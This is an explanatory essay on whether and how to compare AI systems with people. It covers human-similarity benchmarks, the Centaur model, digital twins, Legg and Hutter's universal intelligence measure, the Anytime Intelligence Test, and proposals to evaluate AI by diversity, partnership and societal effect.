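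For each experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated R², the squared correlation between the average human answer and the average model answer across the questions. R² is 1 if the averages rise and fall together perfectly. It ignores constant differences, so a model that rated everyone 20 points more blameworthy than people did could still score 1. To estimate how high a score could reasonably be, they split the human participants into random halves, compared the halves' answers, and corrected for the smaller size of each half.

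| Type of experiment | Number | Random answers | Best model | Best model where human reliability was measurable | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 91 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Images | 82 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Video | 85 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.92 |

The headline figure of 0.43 understates the gap on video. Wu and colleagues could estimate human reliability for only some of the experiments, and on those the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.23. Only Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models have video scores.

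The human figures may set the target a little too high, since they compare people from the same original sample. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three of the 15, Gemini matched the original participants better than the new participants did. In another, its R² was only 0.15.

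### Where the models diverge

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. But its results varied so much within each topic, and even within single papers, that an experiment's design probably matters more than its topic.

Wu and colleagues picked out some extreme cases. In one, people and models were shown an object under a cloth and had to choose which of two uncovered objects it was. Ninety-seven per cent of people correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so nine times out of ten. Gemini's explanation described the cloth as outlining a flat surface with four legs, so it had apparently mistaken the cloth's outline for the object's shape.

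In a number game, people and models were told that a hidden program had produced 15, 39 and 35, and were asked whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of 11 people thought so, but all three models said yes every time, because all the numbers were odd. People seem to have considered other patterns too, such as numbers in the teens and thirties. In a third case, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51. Gemini gave that exact price a probability of 100%, while people gave it only about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000.

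The evidence fits poorly with the idea that similarity is low because the models are better than people. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini resembled people more where it did better relative to them. Eleven experiments are a small sample, but the models are plainly wrong about the draped bicycle.

### Too little variety

People disagree with one another, while a model that answers the same question ten times tends to give much the same answer. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. Each person brings a different history to the question, whereas repeated runs of a model sample a single system, which usually returns its most probable answer.

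A model can match people's average answer without answering as any of them do. If half the participants rate an action 20 out of 100 for blame and half rate it 80, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly, even though no participant gave that rating.

Wu and colleagues got a closer match to human answers when they asked models to predict the whole spread of those answers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, Gemini's typical distance from the human spread on text fell from 0.29 to 0.11. The models evidently contain more information about human disagreement than their own answers show, though predicting how a group will answer is a different task from answering as one of its members would.

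### Why similarity rises slowly

Newer and larger models resemble people more, but Wu and colleagues found that this resemblance improved much more slowly than performance on mathematics, science and coding tests. Their explanation is that developers can generate endless mathematics and coding problems, check the answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones. Developers can't automatically check whether a model assigns the right amount of blame. Physical reasoning problems do have right answers, but a model must first work out from a picture or video what the objects are and how they move.

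This explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it. The two rates of progress also aren't strictly comparable, because R² and the percentage of correct answers are different scales. The explanation does fit another finding, that among open models of the same size, newer ones weren't significantly more similar to people on text or images. Two years of better training methods alone seem to have done little to make those models answer more like people.

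### Centaur

Developers train most language models to be useful, but *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to imitate people. The model, Centaur, is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. Given an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice.

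Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of the training. Their figures imply that it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments it hadn't seen, such as a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. After training, its internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing such tasks better than before.

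Binz and colleagues see a model that predicts behaviour in any domain as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and say the next task is to turn Centaur into such a theory. Their critics doubt that Centaur captures how people think.

Much of the dispute is about what Centaur bases its predictions on. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a transcript contains clues to their next choice that have little to do with the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still beat the specialised models when the input didn't describe the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the input left out the earlier choices.

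Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order always to answer J. On all four, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The result with the order to answer J is weak evidence for this, because the transcript showed a participant ignoring the order, and a good predictor would expect that to continue. Centaur also did worse without the original instructions, so it made some use of them.

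### Predicting a choice and making one

A simple rule can predict behaviour well without behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The left one pays more until round 50, when the odds switch without warning. The player stays on the left machine through round 55, then plays the right one through round 100. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but a program that used this rule to play, starting on the left machine, would never switch.

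In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a similar example to argue that Centaur should also be tested playing alone, with its own earlier choices as input. In a task of this kind, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but was worse at switching after the odds changed, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to predict came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not real people, so this result is only indirect evidence about human behaviour.

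Their second task used human data, and the two groups disagree about it. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play this game alone and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Both results could be right, because players can earn similar totals with different patterns of choices. On a card-sorting test it hadn't been trained on, Centaur made far more errors than people.

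Other critics object that even perfect imitation would explain little. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Binz and colleagues for leaving out established models that describe mental processes step by step, as well as evidence such as eye movements and people's spoken reasoning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching behaviour implies a shared mechanism.

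The critics are right about mechanism, but a good predictor is still useful to psychologists because it shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable and where existing theories fall short. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to improve a simple, readable model of how people choose between two products.

Imitation training also seems to generalize less widely than the first results suggested. In CogGym's text experiments, Centaur had an R² of 0.42, slightly below the 0.48 of an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Unlike Centaur, the ordinary model had been trained to follow instructions, which may account for the difference.

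### Copies of individuals

A model could match the average person and still be unable to imitate any particular one. Several companies sell "digital twins", language models set up to answer as specific people would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, politics, reasoning and economic choices. They then put the same questions to the people and their twins in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes.

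| Information given to the model | Correlation with the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.20 | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.15 | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.08 | 0.734 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.00 | 0.629 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Even random answers score fairly well by this measure, so 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation of 0.20 is more informative because it shows whether the twins of people with high scores also score high. It means that a twin's answers account for about 4% of the variation between people's answers. People don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect twin would fall short of a correlation of 1, but hardly by this much.

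An earlier study of twins reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated that correlation across questions for each person. Almost everyone rates a holiday above a tax audit, so a model that predicted the same sensible ratings for everyone would correlate well with nearly every person's answers by that method, even though it captured no differences between people.

The twins weren't very good at estimating group averages either. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' averages were about as inaccurate as those from a survey of ten people. They list five distortions: the twins differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and were too rational.

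### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adapts the three-party Turing test to find out whether a machine can pass for a particular person in conversation, which surveys don't test. In its Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats with two hidden players about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper. One player is a friend of the interrogator, and the other pretends to be that friend.

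Wellyanto and colleagues first played the game with 30 people in groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers then built a system to imitate the lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. When the system and one of the author's friends both posed as the author, interrogators chose the system in seven of ten rounds. When the system played against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

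These samples are too small to show whether the system is better than the author's friends at imitating him or slightly worse. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, and 13 out of 20 with one from about 43% to 82%. The system also imitated only one person, and the rules discouraged personal questions that would have exposed an impostor, such as what the interrogator had given the friend for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a certain person. Current methods did poorly with acquaintances and much better with strangers.

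### When similarity is useful

Similar answers are good evidence that a model can stand in for people on tasks close to the ones in the test. A designer might use such a model to predict which charts readers will misread, and a psychologist might use one to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the model and people reach them in the same way, because a model trained on human writing or human choices can learn people's mistakes without sharing their causes. The similarity counts for more if it persists when the task changes in ways the training data didn't cover, just as a correct answer counts for more when the test-taker can also state the intended rule.

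For some purposes, similar mistakes are a disadvantage. Suppose a doctor misreads 20 scans out of 100, and a hospital adds an equally accurate machine as a second reader. If the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, it will read 16 of those 20 scans correctly. If its error consistency with the doctor is 0.69, it will read only 5 correctly, and the doctor's other 15 mistakes will probably go unnoticed.

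Human biases are worse when a model copies them, because it may apply them to far more cases than any one person could. If loan officers underrate applicants from a certain neighbourhood, a model that does the same will score well for similarity and treat those applicants just as unfairly. Peng and colleagues rightly count too much rationality as a fault in a digital twin, which is supposed to reproduce a person's answers, but the same trait would be a reason to use a machine that gives financial advice.

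## Should human intelligence be the yardstick at all?

Being more like people doesn't always make a machine better, and some researchers argue that people are also the wrong standard for judging a machine's ability.

### The case for comparing machines with people

People are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. Chen and colleagues relied on this in their *Nature* article. Daily Nous quotes them as calling humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and saying that a pocket calculator lacks it. They think we can recognise such clear cases without knowing exactly where the boundary is. Researchers can also use clear cases to check a proposed test, because a test that ranks the calculator above the person must be flawed.

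John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, also used human intelligence as their standard. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), they took Turing's idea as a definition of the field's goal, which was to make machines behave in ways we would call intelligent in a person, and they never considered holding an actual Turing test.

Comparisons with humans are also easy to understand. Few lawmakers could say what a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means, but most would see why it matters if a system reads scans better than a typical radiologist.

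Employers designed most jobs for people, so anyone deciding whether to give a task to a machine will compare the machine with the person who does the task now. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo considers such comparisons important for work and education because AI might replace workers, displace them or enhance what they can do. A regulator licensing driverless cars also needs to know whether they crash less often than human drivers, which ranking the cars against one another wouldn't show.

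### The case against

If people are the standard, measurement tends to stop at human level. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo describes a cycle in which researchers set a challenge, a system matches human performance, and the researchers switch to a challenge that people still do better than machines. We therefore learn a lot about systems approaching human level but much less about systems beyond it, even though those may require far stronger precautions. Hernández-Orallo wants machines to replace people as both the models to imitate and the judges.

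*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) extends Turing's game to any two agents, so researchers could measure how hard two AI systems are to tell apart without involving a person. But this measures similarity, so two equally incompetent systems could be impossible to tell apart.

A human standard also encourages people to expect AI to progress in order from narrow AI to human-level AI to superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's objection that AI may not develop this way. She describes "savant" systems that far exceed people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Such a system could be dangerous long before it reached human level overall, for example if it was superhuman at persuasion but had poor judgement. The uneven abilities of current models match her description better than they match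 the expected order.

At a 2025 conference in Cambridge for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, the psychologist Alison Gopnik said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only trade-offs (Forward, 2025, *Imitation and Intelligence*). In her view, current AI is good at achieving a set goal but lacks the curiosity and play through which children explore. The contrast is useful, but trade-offs don't rule out general comparisons. Car designers trade speed against fuel economy, yet a new car can be both faster and more economical than an old one.

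Critics also worry that a human standard makes replacing people the goal. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks comparing an AI with a person, each working alone, steer developers towards systems that replace human labour. They fear that this will increase inequality, devalue human skills and eventually leave people disempowered. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict what the AI will do.

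It isn't clear how much benchmarks affect what companies build. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economists usually explain the direction of technology by prices and policy and have seldom studied how benchmarks influence it. A company that can save a salary by automating a job has a reason to do so even if no benchmark exists. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related objection about research, that emphasizing AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify their goals. Both objections are mainly about what the field should aim for. A government could measure how close machines are to human level precisely because it didn't want them to replace people.

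### A definition without people

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes the best-known alternative to a human standard, a mathematical definition of intelligence for any system, whether a person, a dog or a chatbot. Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that most shared a core idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

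In their framework, an agent chooses an action, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

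An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- π is the agent. For any history of events so far, it gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. For any history, it gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
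- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen basic computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the resulting score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next. An IQ test would mark 58 wrong, although nothing in the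 series rules it out.

Suppose there were only three environments. One rewards the agent for pressing the left button, one rewards it for switching buttons every time, and the third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that repeats whatever was rewarded before, and the other can only play chess. The complexities in the table are invented, and a real description of chess would be much longer than six bits.

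| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Keep switching | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.4/8 = 0.275, and the chess program 1/64, or about 0.016. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a basic learner above Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. An agent that remembers more of the past ranks higher than the basic learner, and one that also plans ahead ranks higher still. The highest-ranked agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer could carry out the calculation.

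Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank in universal intelligence. They expect people to do well in very simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No computer can calculate K for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest one that works, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell them from programs that are just slow. We can find a short program, but we usually can't be sure it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and using a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness developed an approximation in *An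 Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but they note that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem because it can change the ranking. Suppose the machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess has a complexity of 2 bits, while "press left" now takes 6. Although neither agent has changed, the learner's score falls to 0.9/64 + 0.4/8, or about 0.064, and the chess program's rises to 0.25, which puts the chess program ahead.

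Switching reference machines provably changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. Even so, a change of four bits in this example multiplied or divided a weight by 16. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, called the measure "entirely subjective" and showed that a badly chosen machine can make even AIXI misbehave drastically.

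In practice, nobody would choose a machine with chess built in. But there is no agreed way to choose among the reasonable machines, so the score depends on someone's decision about which environments count as simple. Someone must likewise decide how much mathematics should count in an AGI score, but that decision is easier to see.

Other critics object to giving simple environments so much weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

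### The Anytime Intelligence Test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the idea into a usable test. They meant it to suit slow and fast systems at any level of ability. An examiner could stop the test at any time and get an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

This required several changes to Legg and Hutter's definition. The test uses a finite sample of environments and a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, and it gives complex environments more weight. Each environment must respond quickly to the agent's actions, so that a short session is informative. It must also be balanced, so that the expected score for random actions is zero. In the full version, the difficulty adapts to the agent's level to avoid wasting time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. Hernández-Orallo and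 Dowe also defined simpler versions that have a fixed length or ignore the agent's speed.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version to 20 students and staff from a university department. The player moves among three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, also move in repeating patterns, leaving rewards or penalties in the cells they visit. The player isn't told which is which and has to work out the patterns. The test had seven rounds, with 350 moves in all. The researchers gave the same test to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards in each situation.

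On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both did worse when the characters' patterns were more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned the algorithm for this kind of environment, which helped it. They also concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough, because the result didn't reflect the real difference between people and Q-learning, which they didn't consider very intelligent.

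That conclusion is sensible, but it relies on the human yardstick. The researchers designed a test that made no reference to human abilities, then doubted it when it failed to rank people above a simple algorithm. Legg and Hutter also started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, and they defended their formula partly by showing that its ranking of simple agents matches our intuitions. A universal test that doesn't rely on people needs other evidence that it is valid. One possibility is to show that it predicts how systems will perform on new tasks, as the demand scales do.

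### Intelligence with limited resources

Legg and Hutter's score measures only how well an agent performs, regardless of how much computation it uses, so even Block's lookup table would get full credit. Other definitions treat limited resources as essential to intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote the AI researcher Pei Wang, who in 1995 defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, AIXI isn't the perfect intelligence, because it never runs short of computation.

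Legg and Hutter reply that a definition of intelligence shouldn't require limited resources. The requirement adds nothing if every real system has limited resources, and if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it the more intelligent of the two just because its brain was smaller.

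Wang's definition of intelligence concerns what a system does when it lacks the time or information to find the best answer. It doesn't divide ability by brain size, so the rat, though a good argument against doing that, isn't an argument against Wang. A person choosing a chess move must choose a few possibilities to consider, while a program with unlimited time could check them all. Both might find the same move, but only the person has had to find it in limited time.

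Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. Scientists never have all the data, can't run every experiment, and have to decide which ones are worth doing. The description is easier to picture than Wang's, but it brings back a human standard, and a demanding one, since most people aren't scientists.

Under these definitions, researchers testing a system should limit, or at least report, the time, data and computing power it uses. Like Chollet's score, Legg and Hutter's already rewards agents that learn from little experience, but it does not reward those that need little computation. People do well on both counts. The psychologist Tom Griffiths made this point at the Cambridge conference by comparing the few pounds of tissue in Kasparov's head with the power that Deep Blue needed.

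### "The next Turing tests"

In August 2026 *Science* published "The next Turing tests", which proposes to stop organising evaluation around human-like intelligence. The paper is by José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins, Lucy Cheke, Laura Weidinger, Umang Bhatt, Tom Griffiths and Stephen Cave. It argues that the Turing test still influences how people think about AGI and superintelligence, although researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago. It proposes evaluating AI from three standpoints, which it calls diversity, partnership and systemicity. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) at Cambridge, to which Bhatt belongs, summarised the paper in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

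**Diversity** means asking whether a system has the right mix of strengths, weaknesses and behaviour for a particular role. Researchers would measure the system's abilities and compare them with what the role requires. Prunty and colleagues' study of jobs is an early example. Researchers would also need to know where the system is likely to fail. At the Cambridge conference, Griffiths said that language models do better when the type of task is common and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. In *From Imitation to Insight*, Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl therefore recommend testing models on pairs of tasks that differ only in these respects. An average score for counting would be misleading if a model could count to 30 but not to 29.

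**Partnership** means asking whether working with an AI empowers people. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of diagnoses right, an AI gets 80%, and the two together get 76%. The AI has helped the doctor, but patients would be better off with the AI alone. A good partnership should do better than either alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, higher than either achieved alone.

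Besides accuracy, Kulveit and colleagues want to measure people's mental effort, their sense of control, whether they trust the AI the right amount, and whether they learn anything. How people use an AI can matter as much as how good it is. In a study by Chen and Chan, non-experts produced work closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the drafts, experts' work got worse because they stuck too closely to its text. Researchers also have to test people again after taking the AI away to detect a loss of skill.

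Such studies are slow and expensive, and their results vary with the people who take part. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing systems alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when the systems are close to release. They expect simulated users to show too little bias, fatigue and variety, and the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had some of the same faults. Data from everyday use are cheaper but harder to interpret. Anthropic classifies 52% of the tasks in its usage data as augmenting people's work, but a task can count as augmenting even if the person is gradually losing the ability to do it alone.

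**Systemicity** is whether a use of AI benefits society overall, including people who never use it. Villegas Moreno and colleagues list possible measures such as well-being, autonomy, fairness, safety incidents and energy use. The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI* (2025) proposes a benchmark of public goals, such as detecting a diabetic eye disease from scans with over 95% accuracy. Meeting that goal would be more useful than solving another puzzle, but the benchmark still measures the system on its own, and accurate detection saves few people's sight if patients can't get treatment afterwards.

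To measure the wider effect, a health service could introduce the system in half of its clinics, chosen at random, and compare how many patients in each half lose their sight, how long other patients wait and how much care costs. Even this trial would miss effects that spread beyond the clinics or take decades to appear. Benefits to individuals also don't always lead to wider benefits. The economist Diane Coyle told the Cambridge conference that many individuals had adopted AI, but gains for organisations and the wider economy were lagging behind. Of the three standpoints, systemicity is the furthest from having a standard test, and people will disagree about how to weigh a benefit to patients against, for example, a loss of jobs.

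### Does anyone need to know whether machines have passed people?

The new standpoints don't treat people as the target, but they still often need people as a baseline. Researchers have to test a doctor alone to find out whether an AI helps, and test the AI alone to find out whether the doctor adds anything. Comparing those two results also shows whether the AI is better than the doctor at that task. The clinic trial also needs clinics where people work without the system. Only a profile matched to a role can do without human scores, though researchers could add them by giving people the same tests.

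The proposal can therefore show whether a system has surpassed people at a particular task, but it doesn't give an overall verdict. Most people who make decisions about AI don't need one. An employer needs to know how well a system does the job in question, and a regulator of driverless cars needs to know about crashes. Kulveit and colleagues note that to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, researchers should test people working with the model, because testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Microsoft and OpenAI did need a yes-or-no answer about AGI, but only because their contract depended on one.

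Governments have a better reason to ask the general question. Kulveit and colleagues cite economic models in which automation takes some tasks from workers while new kinds of task create demand for their labor. The new tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. If machines matched people at nearly everything, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, displaced workers would have far fewer jobs to move to. Declaring that AGI had arrived would be a poor warning of this, because the declaration could come too late and wouldn't show which workers were most at risk. Governments would get a more useful warning by tracking the abilities in which people still have an advantage and how much it costs to have a machine do the same work.
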